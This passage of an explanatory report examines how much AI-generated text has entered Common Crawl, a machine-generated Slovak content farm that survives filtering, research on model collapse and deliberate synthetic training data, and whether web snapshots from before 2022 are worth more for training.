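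The recent fall is probably a failure of detection. He, Govindan and colleagues built test sites with nine newer models, and their system missed every site made with five of them, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Their figures are therefore minimums. Counts of new sites also miss AI text on older ones. Among 34,172 sites with pages from both before and after ChatGPT's release, 14% had later pages that looked clearly more machine-written, compared with 1% when the researchers shuffled the page dates.

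Graphite's plateau need not contradict the accelerating growth that Visokay and colleagues found, because Graphite counts only new articles, while a snapshot also holds older pages. For example, if AI's share of new pages stays at 50% and new pages replace a fifth of the snapshot every year, a snapshot that starts with 10% AI-generated pages will reach 18% after one year and 24.4% after two.

This explains why the total keeps rising, but not why the rise is speeding up. In the example, the yearly gain shrinks from 8 points to 6.4. The acceleration seems real, or at least not limited to one study. Pew Research Center found that the flagged share of .com pages rose by about one percentage point per half-year from early 2024 to late 2025, then by 2.7 points in the first half of 2026. Two possible explanations, neither of them tested, are that AI-generated text is now spreading to pages Graphite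 doesn't count, such as product descriptions and company pages, and that new pages are replacing old ones more quickly.

### What passes the filters

All these estimates describe text before developers filter it for training. *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* gives an idea of what Slovak text remains after filtering. It used a language model with search tools to look for systematic faults in the 26.5 million Slovak documents of FineWeb2, which come from snapshots between 2013 and 2024. A native speaker then judged samples without knowing where they came from.

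The biggest find was a machine-generated content farm on two free hosting services. Its 1.4 million documents made up 5.32% of the corpus but contained 12.3% of the words, because they were unusually long. The native speaker judged 14 of 19 documents sampled from the farm to be junk or not Slovak, compared with 2 of 25 drawn at random from the whole corpus.

Stricter filters of the same kind would have increased the farm's share of the corpus. When the auditors tried higher thresholds for language identification and duplication, 86.6% of the farm's documents passed, against 52.0% of the rest of the corpus, because the software classified the farm's pages as clean Slovak and found no near-duplicates of them.

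The farm made up 38.7% of one snapshot from early 2023 and 0.39% of the last one, in 2024. In a language with few speakers online, a single operator can evidently change the machine-written share of a snapshot within months. The farm's share was already above its average in a snapshot from around the beginning of October 2022, before ChatGPT was released, so an older text generator or a translation program probably wrote at least some of it.

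The language model also flagged a suspected translation farm, on sites with addresses beginning "slo.", which accounted for 0.28% of documents and 3.22% of words. The native speaker found only 1 of 14 documents from these sites defective, about the same rate as in the random sample. The speaker checked whether each document was usable Slovak, not whether a person had written it, so these pages may still be machine translations good enough to pass.

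## Does this text damage new models, and are snapshots from before 2022 worth more?

There is little sign so far that the AI-generated pages in Common Crawl have made new models worse. In experiments, models deteriorate when machine-written text replaces human text for several generations, but the web keeps its old pages and adds new ones. The effect of mixing the two is less clear and depends a good deal on what the machine-written text is like. Snapshots from before 2022 have the advantage of containing almost no text from language models, but models trained only on old pages are worse at predicting new ones.

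### How model collapse works

Model collapse is the loss of quality or variety that occurs when each generation of models is trained on the output of earlier ones. The best-known account is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024).

The basic mechanism is the chance loss of rare content during sampling. Suppose one sentence in a thousand mentions a rare bird, and a model has learned this frequency perfectly. If the model writes 1,000 sentences, the chance that none of them mentions the bird is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. A new model trained only on those sentences cannot learn that the bird exists, and neither can any model trained on its output. Common subjects survive much longer, but if each model trains only on a fixed number of samples from the previous one, eventually only one item remains. Real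 models also learn the frequencies imperfectly, which can speed up the loss.

Shumailov and colleagues tested this with OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They trained it further on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, then split the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block. The next model trained on that output, and so on. When they kept none of the original text, perplexity on real articles rose from about 20 to 28 (lower is better). When they mixed in a random 10% of the original text at every generation, the damage was minor. But those models also trained for ten passes over the data instead of five, so it is hard to say how much of the difference came from the retained text.

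The later models produced more of the sentences to which the first model assigned a high probability, but also some that the first model would almost never have produced. A ninth-generation model continued a passage about medieval church towers by listing jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

### Replacing text and adding to it

In the harsher version of that experiment, each generation's text replaces everything written before it. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that text accumulates on the web. They trained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each model then wrote a new collection of the same size. The error on stories like the originals rose with every generation when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the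 new stories were added to all the earlier ones.

When text accumulates, later models also have more to train on, which might have explained the result. To test this, the researchers ran a third version in which the training set grew at the same rate but contained only machine-written stories. The models still got worse, though more slowly.

A simpler case shows why. In linear regression, a model estimates the relationship between some inputs and an output from noisy examples. Gerstgrasser and colleagues had each model generate the examples for the next and worked out the error exactly:

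error when data are replaced = C × n

error when data accumulate = C × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

Here n is the generation, and C is the error of the first model, trained only on real data. In the tenth generation of the accumulating version, the newest batch makes up a tenth of the training set, so its noise shifts the model a tenth as far and adds only a hundredth as much to the squared error.

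| Generation | Real data left in the accumulated set | Error, data replaced | Error, growing set of generated data only | Error, data accumulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 50% | 2.00 | 1.50 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 20% | 5.00 | 2.28 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 10% | 10.00 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| Limit | 0% | No limit | No limit | 1.64 |

After ten generations, the error is ten times that of training on the original data alone if generated data replace the earlier data, but only 1.55 times if the data accumulate. Even with accumulation, a developer who could recognise the generated examples would still do better to leave them out.

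The experiments with images also suggest that a model can lose some variety even when its average results are acceptable. With accumulated data, a model trained on photographs of faces still varied major features such as gender, but it no longer seemed to generate glasses or other accessories.

*TinyStories* is an odd stand-in for human writing, since GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote it. The experiment also left out new human text, which the web gains every day. *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (2026) objects that this whole line of work follows a single chain of models. On the web, thousands of models draw on shared text and add to it.

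### Can a small share do harm?

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, looked at one round of training on a mixture of real and synthetic data. They also used linear regression, and for a large training set their result is roughly:

error = (noise × number of inputs ÷ number of examples) + p² × c²

Here, p is the synthetic share of the data, and c² measures how far the synthetic data depart from the real relationship. Adding examples shrinks the first term but not the second, p² × c², so the error levels off at that value. Dohmatob and colleagues write that as little as 1% synthetic data can cause this plateau.

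The formula does imply a plateau at 1%, but a very low one. A model trained on unlimited synthetic data alone would have an error of c², and at a share of 1% the floor is a ten-thousandth of that. At 24%, the share of all eligible pages that Visokay and colleagues estimate to be AI-generated, the floor is about 6% of c², and at their 33% for English it is about 11%. The share matters a great deal in this toy model, since going from 1% to 24% raises the floor 576-fold, but the model doesn't give the size of c² for web text.

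This result conflicts with that of Gerstgrasser and colleagues less than it seems to, because the synthetic data in the two papers had different kinds of error. Gerstgrasser and colleagues' data contained only random errors, which average out in a large sample. Dohmatob and colleagues assumed errors in a consistent direction, which averaging can't correct. Text from language models has consistent stylistic patterns, so Dohmatob and colleagues' assumption seems closer to the web in this respect, though c² should fall as models improve.

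The evidence from language experiments is weaker than the mathematical results. Dohmatob and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on mixtures of children's stories and found that moderate amounts of synthetic text slowed the models' improvement. They expected this improvement to plateau with more training but did not observe a plateau. The stories they used as real text also came from a language model. A later theoretical paper, *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026), builds on their work and finds that synthetic data can also help by reducing a model's systematic error.

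Researchers disagree about model collapse partly because they define it differently. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues, looking at the same graph, saw no collapse because the error had stopped rising.

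Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that a catastrophic rise in error is unlikely as long as real text stays in the training data. They expect models to lose some rare material, but can't say how much or how fast. Schaeffer also worked on the Gerstgrasser study, so this is not an independent conclusion. The distinction between overall error and the loss of rare material is still useful, because a model could keep improving on average while it loses information about an uncommon dialect or a little-known historical event, and most tests would not detect the loss.

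### Synthetic text made on purpose

Developers also add machine-written text to their training data deliberately. Language models wrote 1.9 trillion of the 6.3 trillion tokens in Nemotron-CC, a corpus Nvidia built from Common Crawl. That 30% share happens to be close to the estimated AI-generated share of English pages in the August 2026 snapshot. But Nvidia knew which text was synthetic and could choose the source documents, the instructions and the amount, while a developer who downloads a snapshot gets whatever site owners published, without labels showing which text is synthetic.

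The type of synthetic text matters too. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), Kang, Ardalani and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters on mixtures of Common Crawl and synthetic text. For some mixtures, a language model rewrote existing web pages in clearer English or as questions and answers. For others, it wrote textbook chapters from keywords. Models trained on one-third rewritten pages and two-thirds ordinary ones reached the same error five to ten times faster than models trained on ordinary pages alone, at least in long training runs. Models trained only on rewritten pages did no better than those trained on Common Crawl.

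The textbooks were riskier to train on. After about 20 billion tokens, a one-billion-parameter model trained on one-third textbooks began to outperform one trained on Common Crawl alone, but two-thirds textbooks made the model worse. The advantage of the one-third mixture also seemed to shrink in larger models. An AI-generated page on a plumber's site probably has more in common with the textbooks, because a model wrote it from a short request rather than from a human article, but it is likely to be much less informative.

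*Recycling the Web* (2025) reports a similar benefit from rewriting web pages that quality filters normally discard. The study had a language model rewrite the pages and kept the good results. Models with 1, 3 and 7 billion parameters did better when trained on an equal mixture of these and high-quality web pages than on the high-quality pages alone. The discarded pages might have been useless or harmful without rewriting and selection. Wang and colleagues similarly succeeded with translations of carefully chosen English articles.

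Not every study finds a benefit at these shares. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) describes about 300 training runs with models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters and up to 50% synthetic data. Performance fell by 8% to 15% when the synthetic share went above 30%, and it fell most in mathematics and programming. The synthetic share of English pages in Common Crawl is now around 30% before filtering. But a threshold found with one kind of synthetic text may not hold for another, since Kang and colleagues got different results with rewritten pages than with synthetic textbooks.

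A more direct test would be to train two large models on the same recent snapshot, one with the suspected AI-generated pages and one with other pages in their place. No such test seems to have been published at the scale of a commercial model. The detector's mistakes would also affect the results.

### Models trained on single snapshots or years

Hugging Face compared models trained on different snapshots while building FineWeb. For each of the 96 snapshots up to April 2024, it trained two models with 1.8 billion parameters on 27 billion tokens. Some snapshots produced much better models than others, for reasons the company could not identify. The last few snapshots were among the good ones.

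Hugging Face wondered whether text from ChatGPT might have helped models trained on it. It counted seven words and phrases common in ChatGPT's output, including "delve" and "rich tapestry", and found that their frequency was roughly constant until spring 2023 and then rose steeply. It concluded that synthetic text did not seem to do drastic harm in small training runs, but warned that the results of larger runs might differ.

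That result is now mainly of historical interest, because at the growth rate Visokay and colleagues estimate, only about 5% of pages in the April 2024 snapshot were AI-generated, compared with almost a quarter in August 2026. The comparison behind that result also can't separate the effect of AI text from the effects of everything else that changed between snapshots.

Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, used newer data. They took FineWeb-Edu, Nemotron-CC without its synthetic part, and a third corpus called DCLM-Baseline, and divided each by crawl year. They then trained a separate model with 411 million parameters on each year and tested it on every other year in the same corpus. Their measure was excess loss:

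excess loss = error of the older or newer model on a year's text − error of that year's own model

For example, they compared how well the 2015 and 2024 models predicted text from 2024. Excess loss was lowest when the model and the text came from neighbouring years, and it grew steadily as the gap widened. It was also higher when an old model met newer text than when a new model met older text. One would expect this if new snapshots still contain many old pages, while old snapshots cannot contain anything about later events.

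This appears to be evidence against relying on old snapshots, but the experiment does not isolate the effect of contamination, whether harmful or helpful. The newer test text also contains AI writing, which a model trained on such writing should predict better. A low error on the 2024 text could therefore partly reflect familiarity with ChatGPT's style, which a developer would not want to reward.

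However, AI text can't explain the whole pattern, because DCLM-Baseline ends in 2022 and shows the same asymmetry. The changes in vocabulary, subject matter and document length that Thomas and colleagues measured also began long before ChatGPT. Some of these changes came from the crawler. In 2017, Common Crawl widened its coverage, and the number of sites doubled in FineWeb-Edu and tripled in the other two corpora.

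PIT-4B is a set of eight larger models of this kind, each with 4 billion parameters and trained on one crawl year of FineWeb from 2017 to 2024. Su, Wu and colleagues (2026) used them in *What Improves During Pretraining?* to study how models acquire knowledge. The models could also help show whether rare facts become harder to learn from later crawls, though the 2024 crawls predate most of the AI text now in the archive.

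### The case for old snapshots

The strongest argument for snapshots from before 2022 is that their dates are hard to dispute. A page that CCBot copied in 2019 cannot contain text from ChatGPT. For a page copied in 2026, a developer has to trust a detector or the publication date, if the page has one. Text generators existed before ChatGPT, but Visokay and colleagues' check with a commercial detector suggests that they account for very little of the older text.

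The supply of pre-2022 text is also fixed. Shumailov and colleagues argue that developers will need access to the original human-written text to keep rare material in their models, and that those who collected it early have a "first mover advantage". People often compare pre-2022 text with steel made before the first nuclear tests in 1945. Later steel contained traces of fallout, so makers of sensitive radiation detectors looked for older metal, some of it from sunken ships.

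The comparison with old steel fits contamination well but scarcity poorly. Using old steel for one instrument leaves less for the next, whereas anyone can copy an old snapshot, and Common Crawl provides them for free. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the leading AI companies already have this text. It could still become scarce if models need more of it than exists. Without duplicates, FineWeb's snapshots came to 4 trillion tokens, while Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion. A developer who used only pre-2022 pages would probably have to train on many of them more than once.

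Old snapshots also contain spam and, in smaller languages such as Yiddish, a great deal of machine translation. For those languages, choosing an early date removes AI-generated text but leaves the machine translation. The spam may matter less than it seems. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) compared filtered and unfiltered samples of Common Crawl from before 2023. With enough passes over the data, models of at least 330 million parameters did best on the unfiltered sample. That sample had only 670 million tokens, so filtering may have left too little text.

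The lack of recent knowledge is a bigger problem. A model trained only on pages from before 2022 would know nothing of later elections, laws, medicines or software. Thomas and colleagues compared models trained on all FineWeb pages up to a given year with models trained on only the last five years of those pages. The models trained on recent pages usually predicted the following year's web text and medical abstracts better, but neither group was clearly better at predicting scientific preprints on arXiv.

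They also tested recency on a practical task, identifying the type of flaw behind a software vulnerability. A model trained on expert-labelled examples from the latest year was 2.6 percentage points more accurate the next year than one trained on the same number of examples from all previous years. This result comes from a narrow field and a late stage of training, but it is based on correct answers, so familiarity with AI style is a less likely explanation.

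Thomas and colleagues suggest sampling text less often as it ages while keeping some from every period. This would also keep human-written text in the mixture, and Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that errors stayed bounded under that condition. Rare material might still need heavier sampling from the old snapshots than a rule based on age would give it.
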